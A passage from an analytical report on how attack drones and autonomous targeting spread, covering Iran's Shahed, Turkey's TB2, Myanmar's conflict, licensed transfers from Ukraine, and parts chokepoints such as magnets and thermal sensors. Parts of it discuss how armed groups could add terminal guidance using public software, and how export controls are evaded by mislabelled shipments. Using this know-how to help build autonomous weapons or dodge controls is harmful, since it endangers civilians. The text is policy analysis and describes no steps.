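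A UN arms embargo had covered the Houthis since 2015, and foreign navies seized some shipments. This probably made supply slower and more expensive, but smugglers could still bring in engines and electronics in small boats, while the Houthis made bulkier parts in Yemen. The drones' reach kept growing, and in July 2024 one flew more than 2,000 kilometres and killed a man in Tel Aviv.

Russia had a large arms industry but too few cheap long-range attack drones, so it bought Shaheds from Iran and began firing them at Ukraine in September 2022. Iran then helped Russia set up production of its own version, the Geran. Once Russia had the design and the know-how, stopping shipments of finished drones from Iran could no longer stop the attacks.

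Gilli and Gilli's argument fits this case poorly, because a heavily sanctioned country designed a weapon that one of the world's largest arms producers wanted to copy. The argument still explains part of it, since Iran got past the industrial barrier by accepting a simpler weapon that leaves out much of what makes an advanced drone difficult to build. The basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and does not have to search for a target, return to base or stay in contact with a pilot.

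The forecast that drones would have limited effects between states also failed for this class. Air defences can shoot down a Shahed, as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected of drones in general, but the three researchers did not foresee an attacker launching tens of thousands a year at a defender whose Patriot missiles cost more than $3 million each.

### Turkey's Bayraktar TB2

The TB2 is a reusable armed drone with a 12-metre wingspan, made by the Turkish company Baykar. It costs about $5 million, far less than an American Reaper. Turkey developed its own armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any. By the mid-2020s, Baykar had contracts to export the TB2 to more than 30 countries.

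These were mostly open sales to governments. Turkey sold the aircraft with ground stations, munitions and training, and so supplied much of the organisation that Horowitz thought an adopter had to provide. This allowed poor countries with small air forces to use it. Gilli and Gilli were right that few states can build such a drone, but one successful exporter was enough to supply the others.

Almost nobody had expected that exporter to be Turkey. Michael Kreuzer forecast the spread of drones in a 2014 dissertation and checked his predictions a decade later in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*. He found that he was largely right that the most advanced drones would stay rare while tactical ones became common. He did much worse at predicting which countries would become major exporters besides the United States, China and Israel.

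The TB2's military record fits the third prediction well. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan used it alongside Israeli loitering munitions against Armenian forces, whose mostly old air defences coped badly. Ukraine's TB2s hit Russian columns in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, while Russia's air defences were disorganised. Within months those defences had recovered, and Ukraine rarely risked flying the TB2 near the front. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann said in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be a "winning weapon", but the TB2 might have looked like one if the war had ended in April 2022.

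Canada tried to restrict the drone by suspending exports of its targeting cameras in October 2020. It cancelled the export permits the following April, after finding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey switched to a domestic camera and continued selling the drone.

### Myanmar's resistance

After Myanmar's coup of February 2021, thousands of young people began fighting the military with hardly any guns or ammunition. ACLED dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021. The fighters bought Chinese farm drones and DJI quadcopters online or across the Thai and Chinese borders, and learned from videos and from each other how to adapt them. Some had flown farm drones before the war.

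ACLED counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in Myanmar up to mid-2025. The number of strikes is higher, because ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of that battle. In Operation 1027, an offensive that three older ethnic armies launched in October 2023, fighters probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones, according to Arnold. Resistance groups held over 40% of the country by the end of 2024. Drones contributed to these gains, but so did the army's exhaustion and the artillery its opponents captured from it.

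The order in which groups adopted drones is relevant to the dispute over organisational capacity. New groups were the first to improvise with drones, and the older ethnic armies, which had more money and better command, later turned them into a massed air force. Flexibility seems to have helped groups start using drones, and organisation seems to have helped them scale up. This case cannot show whether age or size matters more, because most of the new groups were also small.

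The military caught up after mid-2024, when it bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and set up a drone directorate, which received Chinese and Russian help with training. This comes close to testing Horowitz's theory on a single army. Before 2024 the army had money and drones but no organisation for using them widely, and the drones made little difference, whereas after the reform it used them in large numbers. The test is imperfect because conscription and new foreign weapons arrived at about the same time.

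Drones meanwhile became harder for the resistance to use and to buy. The military installed jammers at almost all its major bases, some with a range of up to a kilometre. One small resistance group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to them. In November 2024, at the military's request, China also began blocking drones and parts at the border. ACLED reports that the price of a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 in 2025, although the falling currency and general inflation account for some of the increase. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, ACLED researcher Su Mon Thant said that the military could order a thousand drones at once, while resistance groups tried to get two in three months.

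Having many independent groups did not make up for this. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that decentralisation encouraged new tactics but fragmented command and made it harder to coordinate large operations. Arnold notes that the resistance had still not adopted fibre-optic drones in 2025, although these defeat jamming and were already common in Ukraine. Myanmar's workshops depended on donations, whereas Ukraine's many makers had a state that paid them and front-line units that tested their work.

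By early 2026 the military was using drones more than the resistance was. Myanmar Peace Monitor recorded 55 drone strikes between 1 January and 25 February, 40 of them by the military, according to *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026). But the resistance has kept some capability. *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (The Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) reports that its drones struck a military helicopter in Magway Region in June 2026. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reported that in September the Arakan Army, an ethnic army, was using electronic warfare to bring down drones supplying a besieged base.

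Events in Myanmar also support the warning about repression. ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths, at least 158 of them civilian, to the military's drone strikes up to May 2025. The military turned to drones partly because soldiers were deserting, which is close to the motive Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann described. But it did not replace its soldiers with drones, and also sent tens of thousands of conscripts to the front.

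### What helped drones spread

| User | Main drones | Supply | Source of skill | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | hobby quadcopters | retailers in several countries | its own engineers and foreign recruits | loss of territory, air strikes, jamming |
| Houthis | Iranian designs | smuggled parts, local assembly | Iran | embargo and naval seizures, slightly |
| Russia | Shahed | Iran, then its own factories | Iran and its own industry | little so far |
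| TB2 buyers | TB2, about $5 million | open sales by Turkey | the manufacturer's training | air defences |
| Myanmar's resistance | farm drones, $3,000 to $6,250 | shops and cross-border traders | hobbyists, engineers, online videos | jamming, Chinese border controls |
| Myanmar's military | farm and military drones | China and Russia | training from both | its own doctrine, until 2024 |

A low price helped in every case, but what counted as low depended on the alternative. A $5 million TB2 is cheap for a government that would otherwise need fighter jets, and a $3,000 farm drone is cheap for a rebel group without artillery. Commercial parts mattered most to groups that no state would supply, because the parts let them start without anyone's permission.

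Having a patron mattered more once the enemy had responded. The Houthis and Myanmar's military both had patrons and kept expanding. The Islamic State and most of Myanmar's resistance had no comparable patron, and both lost their early lead when jammers arrived and supplies became harder to get. Every group had skilled people, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens without them.

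All of these users obtained drones, which weakens the comparison. Groups that sought drones and gave up leave few records, and they may also have had cheap parts and skilled members. The changes within Myanmar are better evidence because they show the same forces before and after they gained or lost something.

No theory did best for every class of drone. Gilli and Gilli were most accurate about the largest and most complex machines, which remain rare. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann best predicted the military effect of drones like the TB2, though a supplier's training made adoption easier than Horowitz's earlier theory might suggest. Most of the forecasters were wrong about one-way attack drones, though Horowitz's emphasis on money and organisation fits Russia, which had both and quickly expanded production of a borrowed design.

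Cronin best predicted who would start using small commercial drones, while Horowitz best predicted who would still be ahead several years later. The sceptics of 2016 were too confident about defence. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the day. Within a year, small arms were the only defence available to troops facing the Islamic State's drones near Mosul, and the Pentagon was starting a $700 million programme to find better defences. But Cronin's claim that states were failing to limit the spread of drones was also too strong, since China's border controls made drones scarcer for the resistance.

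### What piloted drones cannot show

Most of these drones had a pilot, and the basic Shahed flew to coordinates that a person had entered. Rassler found no demonstrated case of the Islamic State using autonomous or pre-programmed drones. A possible early exception is the Turkish Kargu-2, which can find targets by itself and reached the battlefield in Libya. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous targeting in combat.

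The same paper says that autonomous weapons will inevitably become available worldwide and that restricting AI hardware and software is futile. The earlier cases cannot confirm this, because the software itself hardly spread in any of them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly concludes that armed groups have so far gained human skill in war zones, not knowledge of AI.

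The cases may understate how far autonomous drones could spread, because jamming was one of the main things that held back both the Islamic State and Myanmar's resistance. Terminal guidance is designed to overcome jamming, and it also makes the pilot's job easier. The price would not be much of an obstacle either. The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100 in 2025, so adding one to a $6,250 farm drone would raise its price by less than 2%.

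A drone that had to find the military's lorries by itself would also need a model trained on suitable footage. Autonomy would not have helped with China's border controls, which were one of several reasons the price of a farm drone doubled.

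## How autonomy leaves the war zone

An autonomous function can leave Ukraine in a licensed design, a captured wreck, free software or a product sold in shops, or with a person who has learned to use it. A transfer counts as documented if a signed agreement, a recovered object or consistent public records show it. It counts as reported if it rests on unnamed officials, an open investigation or a single account. It counts as only plausible if every step is possible but nobody has shown a case.

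| Route | Drones, autopilots and piloting skill | Terminal guidance and target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed production | documented | documented, between governments |
| Capture and copying | documented | plausible |
| People | documented for state instructors, reported for armed groups | plausible |
| Free software | documented | plausible for armed groups |
| Commercial sale | documented | documented for the computers, reported for a finished weapon |

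### Britain's Octopus

The clearest case of a government deliberately passing on autonomy is Octopus, an interceptor drone that Ukraine has licensed to Britain. It has a cylindrical body with four propellers at the tail and a sensor in the nose. It uses image recognition to steer itself over the last stretch to a Shahed attack drone, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, a 2025 commentary by Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute. Some competing interceptors need guidance from the ground all the way. The British government said an Octopus costs less than a tenth as much as the drones it hits, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DSEI 2025*.

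The British and Ukrainian defence ministries signed the licence in November 2025. It was the first that Ukraine's ministry had granted for state-owned technology, according to the ministry's *British Government representatives were briefed on the latest version of the Octopus*. British factories build the drones and Ukraine receives them, so Britain mainly gains the ability to make them.

The plan was to produce 1,000 Octopus interceptor drones a month from February 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine and UK to roll out 1,000 Octopus interceptor drones each month* (2026), and officials have also spoken of several thousand. Both figures are targets. On 23 January, the British minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the first units should go into production "in the coming weeks", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine* (2026). The factories were therefore supposed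 to go from producing none to producing 1,000 a month almost at once.

Britain also gets updates. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the design changes every six weeks and that live battlefield data feeds into the British production lines. A partner cut off from updates would be four versions behind after six months. It is less clear how much of the software Britain can change. Ukraine agreed to share "intellectual property", which could mean the source code or only the right to build the machine and load a finished program. A factory with only the finished program can keep building Octopus but cannot easily retrain it for a new target.

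Ukraine keeps the drones and the combat testing. It also hopes to keep ownership, and its ministry has applied to register the invention under international procedures. Watling writes that Britain started the project and worked closely with the Ukrainians. But according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine signs licensing deal with UK to produce thousands of Octopus interceptors* (2025), Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, called Octopus entirely Ukrainian. This disagreement could matter if Britain or Ukraine wants to license the drone to a third country.

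Watling says industry had the capacity to build Octopus from February 2025, but legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property inside the Ukrainian government delayed production until the autumn. Russia's drone strikes were severe that summer. Legal control can clearly slow licensed production, in this case by Ukraine's own factories and a willing ally, but it would not have delayed someone copying a stolen design.

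### Japan's Terra B1

The Terra B1 is an interceptor made by Terra Drone, a Tokyo company. *Terra Drone wins Japanese drone contract* (Bell, 2026) reports that it won the first contract under Japan's fast-track procurement scheme in August 2026 and that, according to the company, it was the only one of four shortlisted models to pass the tests. About three months later, Terra Drone had set up mass production in Japan and delivered the order. *Japan Has Established Production of Terra B1 Interceptor Drones With Ukraine’s Assistance* (Safronov, 2026) describes the Terra B1 as the first interceptor with AI target identification and autonomous guidance that Japan has both made and bought.

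There is little evidence that this autonomy came from Ukraine, although the headline suggests it did. Terra Drone developed three other interceptors, the A1, A2 and C1, with Ukrainian companies, according to Nishanth P, in *Japan's Terra Drone establishes defence base in Estonia*, but the B1 is not on that list. The company does say it brought home experience from Ukraine, where it first deployed the A1 in April 2026. Its chief executive, Toru Tokushige, said the main lesson was to develop quickly and upgrade often, because jamming and enemy tactics keep changing, as Bell (2026) reported in *Terra Drone looks to transform Japan’s drone industry*. The company replaced its long development process with repeated rounds of demonstration, use and improvement, a method it could adopt without any Ukrainian code.

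Some autonomy may also be moving into the war zone. In Militarnyi's *Japanese Company Terra Drone Scales Up Production of Ukraine’s New Terra A2*, Tokushige praised Ukraine's speed and low costs but said it lacked key technologies and experience of mass production. He said autonomous systems were "exactly what is expected of us". He had just complained that Ukrainians still do many processes by hand, so he may partly have meant factory automation.

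Terra Drone has also bought into the Ukrainian companies themselves, announcing in June that it would take 50% of two of them, Amazing Drones and Winnylab, through a new Estonian subsidiary. As the largest shareholder, it will have a say in what the engineers work on and where they sell it, even after any licence expires. Japan eased its restrictions on exporting lethal equipment in April, and Tokushige is looking for business in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Decisions about where these Ukrainian designs go next will therefore be made partly outside Ukraine.

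### Plants abroad and what Ukraine keeps

Ukraine is setting up production lines in Slovakia, Finland and Denmark under a programme called Build with Ukraine, according to Grey Dynamics. A Ukrainian representative told Janes that Octopus is not part of this programme. In November 2026, Ukraine and Britain also agreed to make Ukrainian medium- and long-range strike drones in Britain for Ukraine's forces, with British funding, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *UK to manufacture Ukrainian mid- and long-range strike drones under new defense*. Long-range drones now routinely navigate by camera, so those made in Britain will probably do so too.

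Information also flows into Ukraine. The UK government has let the missile maker MBDA release classified details about British parts of the SCALP cruise missile so that Ukraine can assemble the missile at home.

Grey Dynamics describes Ukraine's ten-year deals with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which cover pilot training and doctrine as well as drones, air defence and electronic warfare. The United States has so far mainly shown interest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* that the Pentagon wants Ukrainian know-how and acknowledges that it produces millions fewer drones a year than Ukraine.

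| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What Ukraine keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus in Britain | the design, the right to build it, updates, combat data | the invention, the finished drones, combat testing |
| Strike drones in Britain | production of proven models | the finished drones |
| Terra Drone | half of two companies, joint models, development experience | the remaining shares, combat testing |
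| Gulf agreements | drones, training, doctrine | first call on deliveries if the fighting gets worse |

Iran's experience suggests how long the last column might remain accurate. Iran gave Russia the Shahed's blueprints, software and production know-how. Russia then improved the communications, enlarged the warhead and added a jet-powered version, which surprised Iran. A Western intelligence source quoted by Grey Dynamics said Iran had gradually lost control of the product. Britain is a much friendlier partner than Russia, but it too would need a design's inventor less once it learned to improve the design itself.

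### Captured drones

Drone makers say that an enemy can copy their hardware within weeks but that encrypted software slows copying. The hardware claim is easy to believe for FPV drones, because their frames, motors and circuit boards hold few secrets and the enemy can often order the same parts.

Larger weapons take longer to spread. Kempkey and colleagues recount that the United States captured an Iranian Shahed drone, reverse-engineered it and fielded the copy as LUCAS. When the American military announced a LUCAS squadron in December 2025, Russia had been firing Shaheds at Ukraine for more than three years. The United States may have spent much of that time deciding to build the copy rather than engineering it.

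Encryption makes a program unreadable without a key. But a drone flying in radio silence can't get the key from a distant server, so it has to carry the key on board. How well the encryption protects the software then depends on how well the drone's chip protects the key. Some makers skip encryption altogether, as the Russian makers of the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia did.

Even when the software is encrypted, engineers can also learn from a wreck which camera and processor were good enough, how much they weighed and where they were mounted. Knowing that a computer costing a few hundred dollars can do the job spares them many failed experiments. Encryption therefore probably delays a direct copy of the model much more than it delays a rival product.

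Even an unlocked Ukrainian model may be of limited use to Russia. Ukraine trains its models to find Russian equipment, so Russia could not simply load one onto its own drones, although the two armies share many Soviet designs. Russia might gain more by testing its camouflage against the model to find nets that fool it. A third country or armed group whose opponent uses Soviet-built tanks could use the model almost unchanged. Tracking software is even easier to reuse because it follows whatever the pilot has selected.

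Most of the documented copies, including LUCAS, fibre-optic FPVs and Ukraine's version of the Molniya, are of airframes and control links. Russian and Ukrainian long-range drones both navigate by matching camera images, but this is weak evidence of copying because the method is decades old and developers on both sides can buy the same chips and download the same training tools. Identical code, or two models that make the same unusual mistakes, would be much stronger evidence. Without a published match of that kind, the claim that either side has copied the other's autonomy is plausible but unproven.

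### Fighters, instructors and engineers

People carry knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to approach a target when the picture starts to break up. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people can get this knowledge in war zones but not from a download.

The case that has attracted the most attention involves Latin American drug cartels. In July 2025, news reports said that men linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones, and that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating. Kempkey and colleagues call such transfer routes "already active", but an open investigation is not enough to establish that.

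Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to a count that Kempkey and colleagues cite. The steepest rise, more than twentyfold, came in 2021, before Ukraine founded the Legion in February 2022. The count also ends two years before the reports about infiltration appeared. The cartels evidently learned to attack with drones without Ukraine's help, and Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute the growth to the Legion.

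Men returning from Ukraine could still have made later attacks more skilful. A count of attacks would not show this, because a bomb dropped from a farm drone and an FPV flown through a car window each count as one attack. Investigators would need to know what kinds of drone the cartels were using, how often the drones hit their targets and who had trained the pilots.

Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The same reporting judged that this help played only a modest part in the group's victory, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine in August 2024, after a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman suggested that Tuareg rebels had received useful information before they ambushed Malian troops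 and Russian mercenaries. Ukraine denied involvement. No one publicly claimed that autonomous weapons were passed on in either case.

The best-documented cases of people taking drone expertise out of the war zone are instructors sent by their government. Ukraine sent drone specialists to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). Grey Dynamics also lists Kuwait and Jordan, and counts 201 Ukrainian experts sent to the region to help defend against Iranian Shahed drones.

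A small number of returning fighters can matter. Kempkey and colleagues cite Thomas Hegghammer's finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad returned to take part in a plot at home, but plots involving these veterans were more likely to kill people. The proportion would presumably be higher among men a cartel had sent to Ukraine to learn and return.

Engineers, however, are more likely than pilots to spread autonomy. Terminal guidance takes over the most difficult part of a pilot's job, and soldiers learn to use it quickly. Fewer people can fit a module to an unfamiliar drone and retrain its model when the targets change. A security service that screened foreign volunteers only for FPV training would miss the mechanics and programmers who can do this work.

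### Free software

Some useful autonomy software is free to anyone. Ukraine's footage of its Spiderweb attack on Russian airfields showed the screens of ArduPilot, an autopilot that hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s. Such software can hold a drone steady and fly it along a planned route. Ukraine adopted this program from hobbyists, and an armed group elsewhere can download it too.

Many public image-recognition models can already draw boxes around people, cars and lorries in ordinary photographs. They are less accurate in aerial views, in thermal images or when the target is under a net, but this matters less to a group that is willing to hit any vehicle on a road.

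Someone still has to make the software work with a particular camera, on a small computer, in a vibrating airframe. Export controls and licences won't stop people from trying, because the code is already public. The obstacles are skill and testing, and Kempkey and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the need for specialists in technical work in general. Armed groups could plausibly build their own terminal guidance today, and doing so will probably get easier.

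### Shops and arms dealers

Consumer camera drones already have some autonomy. For about ten years, they have been able to follow a cyclist or a car by camera. This is close to the tracking that an FPV attack drone needs, although the attack drone has to close in at speed rather than keep its distance.

The Nvidia Jetson boards in the Molniya wrecks are American products that developers also use in warehouse robots and cameras. This shows that the computers, an essential part, are also sold openly, but not whether the software on them is. The main possible example of a finished autonomous weapon spreading is still Turkey's Kargu-2, though it remains uncertain whether it used autonomous targeting in Libya.

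Ukraine opened formal arms exports on 27 April 2026, according to Grey Dynamics, and plans to sell only to countries it trusts. These sales may give many more armies terminal guidance. The guidance modules are the size of a bar of soap, and they would be stored in more warehouses, where they could be lost or stolen.

### How anyone would know

Kempkey and colleagues found that human skill has spread but AI has not. That is a fair summary for armed groups, but not for governments, since the Octopus licence covers a drone that guides itself. Even for armed groups, the finding needs some caution, because observers on the ground could easily mistake the first few drones with terminal guidance for FPVs with good pilots.

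A hit beside a working jammer would be suggestive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a group has terminal guidance. Suppose also that attacks near a jammer succeed 70% of the time with it and 10% without it, because the drone trailed a fibre-optic cable or the jammer covered the wrong frequency. After one such hit, the analyst should raise the estimate to

0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 27%.

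The group would still probably be using ordinary drones. A series of hits that left no cable on the ground would be more convincing evidence of autonomy, especially if the targets were moving vehicles, because a drone without a pilot can reach a parked vehicle by flying to its coordinates.

The strongest evidence would be a recovered wreck containing a module with a camera, a computer and working tracking or recognition software. In the same example, suppose investigators would find such a module half the time if the group had terminal guidance, and would mistakenly identify one once in a thousand times if it did not. One find would raise the estimated probability that the group had terminal guidance from 5% to 96%.

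A recovered module could also reveal how its user obtained the autonomy. Investigators might trace its serial numbers to a shop or an army's stores. A model that matched one from Ukraine or Russia would point to capture, theft or a leak, while a public model with few changes would suggest a local programmer. Investigators would need to preserve the module's memory as well as the airframe, and compare its contents with software that Ukraine and its partners have good reasons to keep secret.

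## Parts that come from few suppliers

Autonomy software can cross a border as a file, but a factory still has to make the motors, cameras and batteries of the drone that runs it. A government that could not watch hundreds of assemblers might therefore try to control a part that all of them need. Such a part is a chokepoint if it meets four conditions:

1. Few suppliers make it.
2. Buyers have no ready substitute at a price and in quantities they can accept.
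3. Officials can tell shipments meant for weapons from ordinary civilian trade.
4. A government with power over the suppliers is willing to restrict them.

If a part fails any of these conditions, drone makers can get around the restrictions. Parts often fail the third condition, because most drone parts also have civilian uses and exporters can lie about what they are shipping. Chinese engines for Russian drones have been shipped as "cooling units", according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. A government can avoid this problem by restricting every shipment of the part, but then its own exporters lose civilian customers.

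### Three ways to count dependence on China

Published figures for Ukraine's dependence on China range from 28% to 97%. The highest comes from a survey of 30 Ukrainian makers for *Building the Arsenal*, in which 29 said they imported parts from China. Customs data in the same study put China's share of imported drone parts at 88.9% by value in early 2024 and about 38% in the first half of 2025. The share was 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026).

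The survey counts firms, so one that buys a single Chinese chip counts the same as one that buys all its parts in China. The customs data cover spending on imports and leave out parts made in Ukraine. A third measure, the share of parts made locally, counts a motor wound in Ukraine as Ukrainian even if its magnets came from China. Oleksii Babenko, founder of the drone maker Vyriy, used this kind of measure when he told reporters that 70 to 80% of his components were now Ukrainian, whereas three years earlier nearly 90% had come from China.

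China's share probably fell by less than the customs figure did. ABC News notes that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. If Chinese factories made half of the 72% that customs did not record as Chinese, China's true share would be 64% (28 + 36).

The customs category also seems to miss many imported drone parts. It recorded $135 million of them in 2024, when Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones. That is about $62 per drone, less than the price of one Chinese flight controller with its speed controller. Importers presumably declare many motors and batteries as ordinary goods. Dependence has clearly fallen since 2022, but no single percentage measures by how much.

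### Part by part

Frames are the part most often made locally. Ukrainian makers of plastic and aluminium goods added them to their product lines, and *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China's Industry* (Супрун, 2025) reports that 85% of frames and housings are made in Ukraine. That figure may be a share of firms rather than of parts. In the survey of 30 makers, 16 built frames and ten bought them from Ukrainian firms, which adds up to 87% if no firm did both. Carbon fibre still comes from abroad, but aluminium frames do not need it.

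Motors are harder to source locally. No one in Ukraine made drone motors in 2023. Motor-G, a start-up, began mass production in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025. An FPV drone needs four, so this was enough for about 25,000 drones a month, a tenth of the army's average monthly deliveries that year. Suprun puts the local share of motors at up to 25%, which looks high unless several other firms together make more than Motor-G. That figure is close to the share of surveyed drone makers that bought any Ukrainian motors, eight out of 30.

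Each of these motors contains permanent magnets, and the coils push against them to turn the propeller. Drone makers use neodymium magnets because they are strong for their weight, while cheap ferrite magnets are too weak. China makes more than 80% of the world's neodymium magnets and refines almost all the metals in them. Motor-G buys its magnets there too. In *Drones*, a RUSI paper, Tollast (2025) cites an expert who said a buyer could insist on non-Chinese magnets but would pay ten times as much.

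Drones need only small quantities of magnets, which makes the supply hard to police. Tollast estimates that all the drones Ukraine and NATO have announced plans to buy could need 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is about 0.2% of the 300,000 tonnes China made in 2024, and a few car-parts importers could divert that much without anyone noticing, unless China restricted magnets for everybody. The same amount is almost 30% of the magnets Europe was expected to make in 2025, and carmakers had priority for those.

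Ukrainian firms assemble battery packs but import all the cells. Chinese companies dominate the market for the small, fast-discharging batteries that quadcopters need, but batteries are a weaker chokepoint than that suggests. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, uses cells from South Korea's Samsung, and another firm uses Taiwanese cells. Snake Island Institute puts the price of the finished packs at $90 to $130, about the same as foreign packs.

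Flight controllers are small circuit boards that turn the pilot's commands into instructions for the motors. Up to 25% are local, but "local" mostly means that Ukrainians design or solder the board and load the software. The main processors and motion sensors can come from Europe and Japan. The cheap chip that displays the speed and battery level on the pilot's video comes only from China. A drone could fly without it, but its pilot would not know when the battery was about to run out.

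The main obstacle to replacing all the Chinese parts on these boards is price. Tollast puts a Chinese controller and speed controller at $70, and a pair that meets American rules at about $180. The extra $110 would add more than a quarter to the price of a $400 drone. Even careful buyers may not know what they have bought, since 44% of 200 American firms surveyed in 2024 could not say whether their products contained chips made in Chinese factories.

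Ukraine makes almost no daytime cameras. At least four Ukrainian firms make thermal cameras, some of which cost no more than Chinese models, but by one estimate about 90% of the thermal cameras sold in Ukraine are Chinese. The Ukrainian firms depend on imported sensors and on lenses made with germanium, and China produces more than 80% of that metal. American and European factories also make sensors, but mostly for their own countries. "If China stops their production to us ... we are blinded," Andrii Taganskyi of the camera maker Odd Systems told reporters.

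Ukrainian firms wind 25 to 30 kilometres of optical fibre onto each reel, but they import the fibre. A plant to make it would cost tens of millions of dollars and take years to build. Ukrainian buyers have complained that Chinese sellers accepted their offers and then sold the fibre to Russians who bid more. Telephone and internet companies buy the same material, so a licensing officer would have trouble picking out the fibre meant for drones.

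The small computers that run autonomy software are also imported. Tollast mentions boards from Nvidia and Raspberry Pi, and a cheaper Chinese rival, the Orange Pi, which has turned up on Russian FPVs. Ukraine has no industry that could make the chips, but it does have some assembly. The American-based company Auterion produces its Skynode flight computers in Kyiv as well as Texas. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, but a developer can often switch to a slower board by rewriting some software.

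| Part | Local share in Ukraine | Few suppliers | No ready substitute | Distinguishable from civilian trade | Government that has restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85% (Супрун) | no | no | partly | China |
| Motors | 10 to 25% | partly | partly | partly | China |
| Magnets | none | yes | yes | no | China |
| Battery cells | none | partly | no | partly | China, for one American firm |
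| Flight controllers | up to 25%, with imported chips (Супрун) | partly | only at a higher price | partly | China |
| Thermal sensors and lenses | none; 10 to 25% of finished cameras | yes | only at a higher price | partly | China |
| Optical fibre | none | partly | partly | no | none so far |
| Small AI computers | no chips, some assembly | partly | partly | no | United States and allies, for Russia |

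No part fully meets all four conditions. Thermal sensors come closest, because good thermal cameras have fewer civilian buyers than motors or memory chips. Magnets come next, but only for a government willing to hurt carmakers and wind-farm builders as well as drone makers.

Ukraine's tax rules worsen the dependence on imported parts. Firms pay VAT and customs duty on magnets and wire they import to make motors in Ukraine, but not on imported finished motors. Suprun reports that this often makes Ukrainian parts 10 to 20% more expensive. Yuriy Lomikovsky of IRON, an association of defence firms, wants equal taxes but opposes a compulsory minimum share of local parts, which he thinks would destroy the industry.

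### What happened when China restricted parts

A new restriction can be a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some buyers without a researcher arranging it. Comparing prices and output before and after the restriction shows its effect only if little else changed. But in Ukraine, state orders, tax rules and Russian demand were all changing at the same time.

| China's measure | Price | Delay | Output |
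|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for engines, thermal imagers and radios, September 2023 | some parts tripled by February 2024 | flight controllers very hard to obtain | Ukraine's drones rose from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 |
| Controls on flight controllers, frames, motors, radios and cameras, September 2024 | many parts doubled or more by mid-2025 | 12 of 30 makers reported delays from China | rose to more than 4 million in 2025 |
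| Licences for some rare earths and magnets, April 2025 | samarium offered at up to 60 times its usual price | weeks per shipment | carmakers slowed production |
| Strict review of drone items bound for the United States, August 2026 | no figures yet | slower deliveries expected | no figures yet |
| Licences for more engines, motors, radios and speed controllers, November 2026 | no figures yet | no figures yet | no figures yet |

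The most repeated price figure is a tripling for some parts, which Ukrainian makers were already reporting in February 2024. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* wrongly attributes the increase to controls that began seven months later, in September. The 2023 licences may have caused it, but demand from both armies was growing so fast that prices might have jumped anyway.

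The extra cost of getting round the 2024 controls seems to have been modest. Babenko estimated that buying through third countries added 1 to 2% to the price and said delays were the bigger problem. The Chinese suppliers who wanted double did so only on some items, to cover the risk and trouble of export licences. An FPV still cost $300 to $400 in 2026, so the largest increases cannot have spread to every part or lasted long.

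Some of the delays came from Russian orders rather than China's rules. One manufacturer told Snake Island Institute that shipments from China were hardly late, but that factories had put some of his colleagues in a queue behind large Russian orders. Russians also bought a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month while Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF, was negotiating for its whole output. In another case, a Russian customer moved production lines to Russia, and the Chinese supplier then had motors to spare for Vyriy.

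There is plenty of evidence that China favoured Russia. In one of the best-known examples, China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia and only about $200,000 worth to Ukraine. CSIS dates these shipments to 2023, while Tollast dates them to the first half of 2024. The earlier date must be right, because Tollast's source is a newspaper article from September 2023. The shipments therefore came before China's 2024 rules and don't show how it applied them.

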